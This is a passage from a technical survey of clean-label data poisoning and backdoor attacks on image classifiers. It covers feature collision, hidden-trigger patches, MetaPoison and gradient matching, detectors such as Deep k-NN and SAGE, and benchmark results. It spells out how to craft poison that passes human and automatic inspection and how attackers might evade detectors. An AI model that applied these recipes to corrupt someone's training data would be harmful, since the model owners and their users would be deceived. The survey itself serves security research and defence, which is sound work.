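They tested the attack on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, using an AlexNet feature extractor, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a patch covering less than 2% of the image. The victim trained the last layer on about 800 genuine images of each class plus the poison. With 100 poison samples, the share of patched source images that the classifier still recognised fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while its accuracy on clean images was 98.2%. The next table compares this share with that for the same number of BadNets samples, where a lower figure means a stronger attack.

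| Poison samples | BadNets | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 42.4% | 43.7% |
| 200 | 27.0% | 30.0% |
| 400 | 22.3% | 21.4% |

The results varied by about 15 percentage points between pairs of classes, so little can be concluded from any of these differences. In this setting, the attack was almost as successful with a hidden trigger and correct labels. However, it used a lot of poison. Even 100 poisoned samples make up a ninth of the images labelled as the base class, and 400 make up a third.

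The attack became harder with more classes. In a 20-class classifier, 400 poison samples caused 69.3% of patched images from one chosen source class to be classified as the attacker's class. When the patch had to work on images from any of the other classes, the rate was only 30.7%, because a small set of poisons can't cover the features of every kind of patched image. This was still well above the 5% expected from guessing.

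Retraining more layers weakened the hidden trigger, as it had weakened the original collision. Saha and colleagues made the poison using features from an earlier layer and let the victim train either the last layer or the last three. The classifier still recognised 50.4% of patched images when one layer was trained and 64.6% when three were. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) say in *Sleeper Agent* that this attack is ineffective against networks trained from scratch. Their own hidden-trigger attack works on such networks and matches gradients instead of features.

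## Why collision samples pass inspection, and what reveals them

A team that trains on images from outsiders can check that each label matches its image, filter out images with unusual pixel values, ask people to look for tampering, and monitor the trained model's accuracy. A feature-collision sample can pass all four checks because it differs from a genuine example mainly in its position in the victim's feature space, which none of the checks measures.

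### Labels and accuracy

Checking labels doesn't help because the labels are correct. A second classifier will often assign the same labels if its feature extractor differs from the victim's, since collisions transfer poorly between extractors. A clean classifier built on the victim's own extractor would classify a poisoned dog image as a fish, and one of the detectors below uses this mismatch between label and prediction.

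Test accuracy is also a poor way to detect the attack. Shafahi and colleagues measured an average drop of 0.2 percentage points, or about two extra mistakes on their 1,099 test images. Using a different test set of the same size would typically change the result by as much, and the owner has no unpoisoned model to compare with. A stricter defence measures how each training example affects accuracy and rejects the harmful ones, but it also fails because the damage is to one image that the owner isn't testing.

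### How a faint change moves the features

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One possible feature is a weighted sum of these numbers, $\phi(x) = w\cdot x$. If $w$ has length 1 and its weights are all the same size, some positive and some negative, each weight is $\pm 1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about ±0.018.

The attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, or 0.031. If the attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, all 3,072 contributions add up:

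$$\Delta\phi = 3072 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{3072}} \times \frac{8}{255} = \sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

If the signs of the changes are random, their contributions mostly cancel, and the feature typically shifts by only about 0.03. Coordinated changes of the same size move it 55 times as far, though both can look like the same faint noise to a person. A network can therefore be insensitive to ordinary camera noise and still respond strongly to computed noise of the same strength.

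Now suppose that the base image and the target are 1.74 apart in this feature, and that the attacker minimises the collision objective with $\beta = 0.25$. The cheapest way to shift the feature by $s$ is to change the pixels in proportion to $w$, which adds $s^2$ to the squared pixel distance. The attacker therefore minimises

$$(1.74 - s)^2 + 0.25\,s^2$$

The minimum is at $s = 1.74/1.25 = 1.39$. The poison closes 80% of the gap with a change of about 6.4 steps out of 255 per value.

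The possible shift in a feature grows with the square root of the number of values in the image. A 224 × 224 photograph, a common size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values, so a coordinated change of only 2 steps would shift a feature of this kind by 3.04. This helps explain why Shafahi's group succeeded every time on ImageNet photographs with changes of at most 2 steps, whereas attacks on CIFAR-10 often used much larger changes.

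In a real network, a full collision has to match hundreds of features at once, and each one uses some of the allowed pixel change. Closing the same gap in each of four features whose weight vectors are at right angles doubles the typical change, to about 13 steps per value. But a real network may amplify some pixel patterns far more than this unit-length feature does, which would make the attack easier.

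A filter on pixels fails because the poison is so close to its base image. In the example, the two are 1.39 apart in pixel space, while two unrelated pictures whose values typically differ by a quarter of the range are about 14 apart. A filter that accepts the base image will therefore nearly always accept the poison.

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested several automatic methods for picking the 100 cleanest-looking images from a CIFAR-10 class poisoned with feature-collision samples. A random choice would contain 90 genuine images. Picking the images whose pixels were closest to the class average also gave 90.

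### How faint the published samples were

All this assumes that the attacker keeps the change small, but the changes in several published attacks were not small. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated these attacks and found that poison samples described as "clean" often had obvious distortions. In one example, the original collision attack made a cat unrecognisable, and in another, Convex Polytope covered an airplane in heavy noise.

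The experiments permitted such changes. The collision attack on CIFAR-10 penalised large changes but set no hard limit, and Convex Polytope allowed changes of up to 25.5 steps per value. Blending the target into the base image increases the distortion. At 30% opacity, a white part of the target laid over a black part of the base changes those pixels by about 76 steps.

Schwarzschild's group then limited the attacks to 8 steps and ran 100 trials of each, with random targets and classes. The collision attack's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, while Convex Polytope's fell only from 88% to 80%. The hidden-trigger backdoor's rate fell from 69% to 59% in their table, although they describe the result as unchanged in the text.

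The collision attack was used against a victim that retrained every layer, and the other two were used against a frozen feature extractor. Faint changes can therefore be enough against a frozen extractor, but the original recipe for full retraining needed changes that people might see. Shafahi's group had been more optimistic about that recipe. They thought an auditor who didn't know the target and didn't see all the samples side by side would probably not flag them, but they did not report a test with human inspectors.

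### People asked to find poison

Zeng's group tested whether people could spot poisoned images, using 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 datasets from CIFAR-10, each with 1,000 images, 10% of them poisoned, and gave each dataset to three annotators. The annotators saw every image in their dataset with its label and judged whether it was clean.

In a test by Zeng's group, annotators caught 91.67% of the samples whose labels alone had been changed. For five attacks that altered only the image, as feature collision does, they missed over 86% of the samples. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90%. The annotators also flagged about 9% of the genuine images, so their flags did little to distinguish these poisoned images from genuine ones. The test used CIFAR-10 images, which are tiny and often blurred, and Zeng's group did not repeat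 it with larger ones.

A larger study, *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), found that people notice more than this. It collected 1,526 questionnaires from computer science students, who judged images altered by ten evasion attacks and ten backdoor attacks. The backdoor images included the poisoned training images of the hidden-trigger attack, but the study did not test any targeted collision attacks.

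| What the students could compare with | Altered images detected | Genuine images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The original of each image | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| Three genuine images from the same dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% |

Students with no reference images detected more manipulated images than those with three, but only because they were more likely to flag any image. The averages also include attacks that add an obvious patch, which students detected about 90% of the time. Faint noise from evasion attacks, mostly limited to 8 steps, was harder to see, and students detected it 49% to 62% of the time. They detected backdoors that use noise, a group that includes the hidden trigger, 70% to 80% of the time. Noise was easier to spot on plain digits than on detailed photographs.

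Inspection would not be a practical defence even at these rates. Suppose that 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poison and that an inspector has a few genuine images for reference. At the average rates above, the inspector would catch 31 poison samples and wrongly flag more than 6,200 genuine images. The students took a median of 66 seconds to judge 20 images, so one person would need about 46 hours to judge the whole dataset.

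Newer attacks may be even harder to see. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who had been briefed on typical triggers did no better than chance at picking one poisoned image out of five. The attack was a clean-label backdoor rather than a collision, but the result supports Zeng's finding that people are unreliable at spotting poisoned images when the label is right and the change is faint.

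### Neighbours with the wrong label

A collision sample is much easier to spot in the victim's feature space. A poisoned ship that collides with a frog has to lie near that frog, which usually lies among other frogs, so the poison is usually an example labelled "ship" surrounded by examples labelled "frog". The attacker can't simply move it back among the ships, because its effect on the target depends on where it lies.

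Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, built a detector on this conflict. It works as follows:

1. Compute the features of every training example.
2. For each example, find the $k$ examples whose features are nearest to its own.
3. Find the most common label among those neighbours.
4. Discard the example if its own label is different.
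5. Train on the rest.

The choice of $k$ matters because poison samples can vote for one another. Suppose five poisoned ships lie close together among the frogs. With $k = 3$, all of a poisoned ship's nearest neighbours may be poison, and the defender keeps it. With $k = 11$, at most five votes can come from poison, so at least six come from frogs and the defender discards it. In general, $k$ should be more than twice the number of poison samples. The defender doesn't know that number, but can choose a large $k$ to be safe.

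Peri's group tested the method only on attacks that had succeeded without a defence. Against 16 sets of 50 collision samples, with $k = 5{,}000$, it removed 799 of the 800 poison samples and 0.6% of the genuine images. Against 102 sets of five Convex Polytope samples, with $k = 50$, it removed all 510 poison samples and 4.3% of the genuine images. No attack succeeded after filtering.

A defence tested for comparison discarded the images furthest from their class average in feature space. It caught 509 of the Convex Polytope samples but only 395 of the 800 collision samples, even though the 1% discard quota in the collision test equalled the number of poison samples in the class, which was 50. A sample can lie among neighbours from another class without being especially far from its own class average.

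If $k$ is very large, the neighbourhood of a genuine frog may include all the frogs and many images from another class, and the vote can go against it. Peri's group recommended a $k$ between one and two times the number of examples in the largest class. When $k$ was more than four times the size of that class, the defence removed so many genuine images that test accuracy fell sharply.

A small target class is also harder to protect, because it may have too few images to outvote the poison among them. In the tests, protection weakened when the target class had less than about 70% as many examples as the others. Copying its images until the classes were equal in size restored the protection.

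In the tests, the defender had the important advantage of a feature extractor trained on clean data. Someone training a network from scratch on suspect images may not have one. Training would then fit the extractor to the poison's labels. This could move the poison back among its own class, as happened to the single poisoned frog when Shafahi's group retrained every layer, and its neighbours would then share its label.

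### Unusual directions and clusters

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, both from 2018, look for patterns that many poison samples share. They were designed for backdoor attacks, where hundreds of training images may contain the same trigger. Both methods examine the features of a network trained on the suspect data, one class at a time.

Spectral signatures uses the direction in which a class's features vary most. The detector scores each example by how far it extends in that direction and removes the highest scores. If a fraction $p$ of the class has moved a distance $d$ in one direction, the variance in that direction grows by

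$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

Suppose the variance of genuine examples is 1 in every direction and the trigger moves features by 5 units. If 10% of the class contains the trigger, it adds 2.25 to the variance along its direction, which therefore stands out. Five poison samples among 5,000 images add only 0.025, and the direction of greatest variance will probably be unrelated to them. A targeted attack that needs few samples can therefore evade the method without special effort.

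Activation clustering divides the features of each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as poison. It works if the trigger makes poisoned images form a cluster separate from the genuine ones. Peri and colleagues point out that samples placed around a target, as in Convex Polytope, don't always form such a cluster.

Published tests support these doubts. In the META-SIFT experiment, a spectral filter selected 100 images from the class with collision samples. Of these, 87 were genuine, slightly fewer than the 90 expected from a random choice.

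Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) found in *SAGE* that even clean-label backdoors can defeat both kinds of defence. Activation clustering cut the success rate of one such backdoor, Narcissus, from 91% to 4%, but had almost no effect on three others, which still succeeded about 89% to 94% of the time. The same three succeeded 56% to 90% of the time against SPECTRE, which refines the spectral method by estimating the normal variation of each class more robustly.

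### Comparing images with verified examples

Another approach compares suspect images with verified examples, but many such methods require every verified example to be clean. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that used 100 trusted images. It found 99.95% of BadNets samples when all of them were clean, but 3% when one was poisoned. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, 100 randomly chosen images have a 63% chance of including at least one poisoned sample, and the annotators' results suggest that people would often miss it.

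SAGE, the detector that Han's group proposed, uses confirmed poison as well as clean images. Its standard verified set for CIFAR-10 contains only 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two confirmed poison samples from the class whose label the attacker uses. For each remaining image $x$, SAGE computes

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

where $s_j$ is the cosine similarity between the features of $x$ and those of verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if that image is poison and 0 if it is clean. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. SAGE discards $x$ if the result is at least 0.5.

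With $\tau = 13$, one of the values the paper reports, an image with a similarity of 0.8 to both poison samples and 0.5 to all 20 clean images scores 0.83, and SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poison samples is only 0.6, its score falls to 0.27 and SAGE keeps it.

Twenty-two images are far too few to train a network, so Han's group trained the feature extractor on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. The extractor learned to predict the classes of some images from their similarity to others, using the same formula. The detector uses it without retraining, so the poison can't influence the extractor's features. Scanning 50,000 images took four minutes.

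The group tested SAGE and Deep k-NN on feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. Gradient matching makes poison samples that push the weights in the direction the attacker wants, instead of placing the samples near the target. The victim in the gradient matching test trained from scratch. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with 500 poison samples and a budget of 16/255, and each success rate comes from 20 trials.

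| Attack | Success with no defence | Success with SAGE | Success with Deep k-NN | Poison among images removed, SAGE | Poison among images removed, Deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 0% | 10% | 497 of 769 | 85 of 273 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 0% | 0% | 496 of 832 | 176 of 363 |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 5% | 10% | 480 of 897 | 39 of 225 |

SAGE found nearly all the poison and discarded less than 2% of the training set. Deep k-NN found far less than the 99% reported in its own paper, yet it stopped most of the attacks. The rate in that paper was probably higher because the older attacks had looser limits and produced closer collisions. Under a tight limit, many samples may never get far enough from their own class for the vote to go against them, and those samples may also contribute less to the attack. This explanation fits the results for Bullseye Polytope,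 where Deep k-NN found 65 samples at a budget of 8 steps and 219 at a budget of 22.

In the gradient-matching test, accuracy on clean images was about 95% without a defence and 90% after SAGE. Removing data probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because accuracy was also about 90% after Deep k-NN removed only 225 images. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the 250 Bullseye Polytope samples but reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

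The main difficulty is finding two confirmed poison samples. If 1% of the data is poison, a perfect inspector would need to examine about 200 images on average to find two. An inspector who catches 14% of poison samples, like the annotators in Zeng's test, would need to examine about 1,400 and would also wrongly flag more than 100 clean images. Han and colleagues suggest that confirmed samples could come from forensic work or from investigating an earlier incident. They did not test what happens when an image verified as clean is actually poison.

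The choice of clean examples also matters. When Han's group picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 genuine images, compared with about 200 with the balanced set in the same test.

The detectors need different resources:

| Detector | Verified examples | Feature extractor | When it tends to miss poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | None, but most labels must be right | One that the poison has not influenced | The poison lies among its own class or outnumbers its neighbours |
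| Spectral signatures | None | Trained on the suspect data | The samples are few or share no direction |
| Activation clustering | None | Trained on the suspect data | The poison forms no separate group |
| SAGE | About 20 clean images and two poison samples | Trained on a separate dataset | The verified poison does not resemble the rest |

### Attackers who know the detector

All these results come from attacks that did not try to evade the detector. The older outlier filters also looked effective against such attacks, until attackers began to take the filters' limits into account.

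An attacker could try to evade Deep k-NN by outvoting the target's class, but with $k = 5{,}000$ on CIFAR-10 that could take more than 2,500 poison samples in the same neighbourhood, about 5% of the dataset. The attacker could instead keep each sample closer to its own class, but this weakens the sample's effect on the target. Attacks that surround the target can place individual samples farther from it, since only the samples' weighted average has to lie near the target.

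To evade SAGE, an attacker would want poison that resembles the verified clean images more than the verified poison. Such poison is hard to compute without the extractor's weights, and the defender usually chooses the verified images after the attack. Han's group considered another strategy more fundamental, which is to make the poison samples unlike one another so that confirming two of them would do little to help the defender find the rest. The attacker would need neither the extractor nor the verified set, but each sample might do less damage. The group has not yet measured how much less.

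## 2020–2023: poisoning networks trained from scratch, and the first common test

A feature collision needs a fixed feature extractor. When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker can't know where the target will end up in feature space, and training on the correctly labelled poison can undo the collision, as it did in the AlexNet test by Shafahi and colleagues.

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) added feature-collision samples to CIFAR-10 and trained networks on the poisoned data from random weights. Every attack failed, whatever the share of poison, so the team returned to the bilevel problem, which accounts for training explicitly.

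### MetaPoison: looking two steps ahead

Earlier bilevel attacks had tried to follow the effect of poison through as much of the training run as possible. MetaPoison follows it through only two steps. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of a partly trained surrogate model, $F$ the training loss on clean data plus poison $P$, and $A$ the loss of the target image under the label the attacker wants it to receive. The attacker computes

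$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\nabla_\theta F(\theta_0,P), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\nabla_\theta F(\theta_1,P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \beta\,\nabla_P A(\theta_2)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The poison affects $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, so the chain rule gives the derivative of $A(\theta_2)$ with respect to every pixel of the poison.

The one-weight example from the early bilevel attacks shows why two steps can be enough. With the poison at $x = 1$, the fully trained weight changes by −0.306 per unit of movement in $x$. Starting from $w = 0.5$ with a step size of 0.05, one step gives an estimate of −0.2 and two steps give −0.27, or 88% of the true value. Each further step shrinks the remaining error by the same factor. In a deep network, the loss curves gently in many directions, and two steps capture little of the effect along those. But the attacker doesn't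 need an exact answer for one training run, since the victim will train with different random weights and a different image order.

Generalising to unknown runs was the harder problem. Poison computed on a single surrogate fitted that network at that moment of training and did nothing to a new one. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates at different stages, one untrained, one trained for a single pass over the data, and so on. Each round of the attack works as follows:

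1. Copy every surrogate and train each copy for two steps on data that includes the poison.
2. Measure the target's loss on each copy and average the results.
3. Change the poison's pixels to reduce the average, then undo any change that exceeds the perturbation budget.
4. Train the original surrogates for one more pass over the data, and restart any that have reached the last stage from new random weights.

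The poison was finished after 60 rounds. Each pixel value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255, in addition to a slight recolouring that replaced each colour with a similar one.

Tests of the separate parts supported the design. Looking only one step ahead produced weaker poison, while anything from two to nine steps worked about equally well. A single surrogate was useless, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at around 24. Removing the restarts lowered the success rate over 100 victims from 60% to 51%.

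Two steps of training on the poison never changed the target's class in the surrogates. In one test, the attacker's average loss fell from about 9 to about 4 within 25 rounds, but misclassification required a loss below zero. However, the poison pushes the weights slightly each time the victim trains on it, and the victim trains for thousands of steps. The average loss on the surrogates is also a poor guide to the final result, because it stopped improving after 25 rounds while the poison kept getting more effective for up to 200.

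### What MetaPoison achieved

The main test used ten target images for each pair of classes and trained six victim networks from scratch for each target. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the networks gave the target the attacker's chosen class in 40% to 90% of trials, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. ResNet20, a small version of a widely used network design, classified target birds as dogs 72% of the time. The success rate fell steeply as the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%, though a single altered dog image occasionally caused a ResNet20 to misclassify the target. Accuracy on other images hardly changed until the poisoned share reached 10%.

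The attack's success depended more on the specific photograph than on the pair of classes. When Huang and colleagues used poisoned frog images to attack 20 airplane photographs, the success rate varied widely from one photograph to the next.

The attack was also stronger than feature collision when the victim retrained an already trained network, which was feature collision's own setting. About 25 poison samples among 50,000 images were enough for 100% success, without blending the target into the base images. In feature space, the poison did not lie on the target or even within the target's class. When the victim trained from scratch, the target gradually moved out of its own class and into the poison's during 200 passes through the training data.

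Because the attacker can choose any outer objective, the same method can serve other goals. In a self-concealment attack, someone alters photographs of themselves so that a system trained on those photographs later fails to recognise them. Huang's group simulated this by poisoning bird images so that a target bird would be misclassified as anything else, and did the same with airplanes. With 10% poison, the attack worked in 100% of trials for birds and 95% for airplanes. In another test, they spread the same amount of poison over all ten classes and got a target bird classified as a class of their choice 40–50% of the time.

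An attacker can't always count on the victim collecting every poison sample. When the group computed 5,000 poison samples together and gave the victim a random 500 of them, the attack was stronger than when they computed only 500 and gave the victim all of them. They suggested that a larger set might be easier to optimise, but did not test this explanation.

They also attacked Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on a customer's labelled images without revealing its architecture or training settings. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images poisoned using a ResNet20 surrogate, and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target bird images. With 0.5% poison, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded. Because the attackers were also the customer, the test shows that the poison works on an unknown training procedure, but does not show that an outsider could get it into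 a customer's data.

MetaPoison took about six hours on one graphics processor to compute 500 poison samples for CIFAR-10. The computation grows with the size of the dataset, because the attacker has to keep training all 24 surrogates.

### Gradient matching

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), again including Huang, found an approximation that took less computation. They started from the attack that someone who controls the labels would choose, adding the target image to the training set with the wrong label. Each time the victim trained on that image, the weights would move in a direction that made the wrong answer more likely. A clean-label attacker can't add that example, but can alter other images so that training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction.

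Let $t$ be the target and $y'$ the label the attacker wants for it. The gradient of the mislabelled target and the combined gradient of the poison samples are

$$g_t = \nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(t;\theta),\,y'\big), \qquad g_p = \sum_j \nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(f(x_j;\theta),\,y_j\big)$$

and the attacker changes the pixels of the poison to minimise

$$B = 1 - \frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

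The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, in a network with only two weights, let $g_t = (3, 4)$ and $g_p = (4, 3)$. Their dot product is $3\times4 + 4\times3 = 24$ and each has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and $B$ is 0.04. Making $g_p$ ten times as long would not change $B$. The attack matches only direction because the lengths of gradients vary greatly during training, and no poison could match them all. For some small, thin networks, though, matching length as well made the attack stronger.

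### Why alignment lowers the attacker's loss

If the victim takes a small step of size $\alpha$ against some gradient $g$, the attacker's loss $A$ changes by about

$$A(\theta - \alpha g) - A(\theta) \approx -\alpha\; g_t\cdot g$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $g = (4, 3)$, the loss falls by 0.24. A step along $g_t$ would lower it by 0.25, so the poison achieves 96% of the reduction that the mislabelled target would. If $g$ were at right angles to $g_t$, the loss would stay the same to a first approximation.

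For longer steps, the curvature of $A$ can cancel the gain. If the slope of $A$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the loss is certain to fall only when

$$\alpha < \frac{2\,g_t\cdot g}{L\,\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

which is $1.92/L$ in the example. Geiping and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a whole training run. If the steps are small enough and the angle always stays clearly below 90 degrees, the victim ends up at a point where the attacker's loss can't be lowered by a further small step. This may be only a local minimum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee misclassification.

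The condition on the angle is hard to meet because it applies to the gradient the victim follows, which includes all the clean data. A batch of 128 images with 1% poison contains, on average, little more than one poison sample. The attacker also aligns the gradients at a single set of weights, those of an already trained network, while the victim starts from different weights. Geiping's group measured the cosine of the angle throughout the training of a ResNet-18, a larger relative of ResNet20. On clean data, the cosine was positive early in training and then turned negative, so ordinary training pushed the target away from the attacker's label. On poisoned data, it stayed positive to the end.

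Unlike a feature collision, the objective involves the weights of every layer. The attack can therefore influence how the feature extractor develops.

### Cost and results on ImageNet

The attacker needs one trained network, which can be public, and the images to be poisoned, but not the rest of the victim's data. Each of the 250 optimisation steps differentiates the poison's gradient once, without simulating training. This makes the attack fast enough to run eight times, starting from different random changes to the images, and keep the best set of poisoned images.

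Most model owners randomly shift and mirror their images during training to add variety, a practice called data augmentation. Poison computed without augmentation succeeded in every trial against a victim that didn't use it, but in only 32.5% of trials against one that did. When the attacker applied random shifts and mirroring while computing the poison, success against the victim that used augmentation rose to 91%.

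Geiping and colleagues then ran the same procedure with other objectives to attack networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Each result in the table is an average over ten targets with 1% poison.

| Attack | Six-layer network, changes up to 32 steps | ResNet-18, changes up to 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
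| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |

Collisions worked on the small network when the changes were large, so they do not always fail against networks trained from scratch. They may have worked because the small network's features were similar enough from one training run to the next. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MetaPoison, whose designers had tuned it for a budget of 8 steps with recolouring. On the small network, it ran with 16 steps because it did worse with 32.

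ImageNet has over a million training images in 1,000 classes. The group estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison the dataset for a ResNet-18. Gradient matching took less than four hours. With 0.05% of the images poisoned and pixel values changed by at most 8 steps, it fooled a ResNet-18 trained from scratch in eight of ten cases. With so few cases and only one victim for each, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

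Poisoning 0.05% of ImageNet meant altering roughly half the pictures in one class. All the poison samples come from the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target, and a class makes up only about 0.1% of ImageNet. In the tests with 0.1% poison, the attacker altered essentially all the pictures in that class.

The group uploaded a poisoned ImageNet, with changes of up to 32 steps, to Google's service and trained five models there. The attack had one target, an image of an otter that the models were meant to classify as a Labrador retriever. That label was among the top five predictions of every model but ranked first in only one.

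### Testing the attacks under equal conditions

A survey of 28 organisations found that data poisoning was the attack on machine learning that worried them most. It was hard to tell whether this worry was justified, because each research group tested its attack with its own networks, datasets and limits. Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt four clean-label attacks and changed the conditions one at a time. They ran 100 trials for most settings, choosing the target, the classes and the base images at random. The original papers had often used fixed pairs of classes and fewer trials.

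Three of the attacks were feature collision, Convex Polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor. The fourth was the clean-label backdoor that Turner, Tsipras and Madry introduced in 2018. Its goal is to make the network associate a small patch with a class without any wrong labels. If the attacker simply pastes the patch onto correctly labelled dogs, the network can recognise the dogs by their appearance and has little reason to learn the patch. The attacker therefore first makes each base image $b$ harder to recognise:

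$$\delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(f(b+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The attacker then adds the patch to $b + \delta$. The patch is now the easiest clue to the label, and the victim learns to rely on it. Unlike the hidden trigger, the patch is visible in the training images.

The table gives success rates for the original settings, or settings close to them, and for single changes to these settings.

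| Setting | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard optimiser and data augmentation | 51% | 19% | 1% | 11% |
| Victim is a ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Changes of at most 8 steps | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Extractor trained on another dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's architecture unknown | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
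| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% | – | – |

An appendix puts Convex Polytope's success rate with the standard optimiser and augmentation at 12% instead of 19%, but either figure is a steep fall. The standard optimiser is stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which most people used to train image networks at the time. The first two attacks had been tested only on networks trained with Adam, a different optimiser. Augmentation alone caused much of the fall. With Adam and augmentation, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time and Convex Polytope 37%.

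In earlier tests of transfer learning, the victim reused an extractor trained on the same images as its last layer, or on a set that included them. Schwarzschild's group corrected this flaw by training the extractor on CIFAR-100 and the last layer on CIFAR-10 (the row for another dataset). Three of the attacks became much weaker, but Convex Polytope succeeded every time against a frozen extractor that the attacker knew.

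The two targeted attacks depend closely on one exact photograph, as the row for a mirrored target shows: both failed in most trials. Backdoors avoid this problem but depend on the patch. Shrinking the hidden-trigger patch from 8 × 8 pixels to 3 × 3 lowered its success from 69% to 20%. Replacing the clean-label backdoor's patch with the hidden-trigger one, at the same small size, lowered its success from 86% to 2%.

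### Why a percentage is a poor yardstick

Researchers usually report the amount of data an attacker controls as a share of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept this share at 1% and varied the size of the set, keeping the other conditions close to the original ones.

| Training images | Poison samples | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
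| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

On the smallest set, Convex Polytope looks like the most dangerous attack and the clean-label backdoor looks like a failure, but their positions are reversed on the largest. Saying that an attack "works with 1% poison" therefore means little without the number of images. The reversal may occur because Convex Polytope has to overcome the genuine images that resemble the target, which become more numerous as the dataset grows, while the clean-label backdoor has to teach the network a new pattern, which may take a minimum number of examples.

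The number of classes also affects how much of a class the poison fills. In CIFAR-10, poison that makes up 1% of the data and belongs to one class is a tenth of that class. In ImageNet, 0.1% of the data fills a whole class. To see how much of a class one attacker might supply, Schwarzschild's group searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The largest source provided between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. An attacker who supplied a tenth of one ImageNet class would control 0.01% of the dataset, a fifth of the smallest share for which Geiping's group reported its 80% success.

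### The standard tests and their results

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set common conditions for comparing attacks. Poison samples may differ from their base images by at most 8 steps, and backdoors may use a 5 × 5 patch. In the transfer tests, the victim trains only the last layer, on data that was not used to train its feature extractor. For CIFAR-10, that data consists of 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. When the victim trains the whole network from scratch, the attacker controls 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images or 250 images in Tiny ImageNet.

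| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unknown extractor | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, known extractor | Tiny ImageNet, unknown extractor | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 1% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 9% | 2% | 100% | 11% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |
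| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 7% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden trigger | 10% | 10% | 3% | 3% | 1% | 0% |

An appendix gives slightly lower figures for some of the CIFAR-10 transfer tests, such as 16% for feature collision, but ranks the strongest attacks in the same order. Bullseye Polytope was only slightly better than Convex Polytope in its own paper, but it was far better in this comparison when the attacker knew the extractor. Against an unknown extractor, no attack succeeded much more than 10% of the time.

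When networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, gradient matching was the only attack that succeeded more than occasionally. Its 26% average combines 45% on a ResNet-18, the architecture the attacker had used, 25% on a MobileNetV2 and 8% on a VGG11, an older design. Bullseye Polytope's result on Tiny ImageNet is odd for a collision attack. That test had only 25 trials, so the rates of 44% and 32% represent 11 and 8 successes, too close to rank the two attacks. The attacker there knew the architecture and controlled half of a class, with 250 poison samples out of 500, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10.

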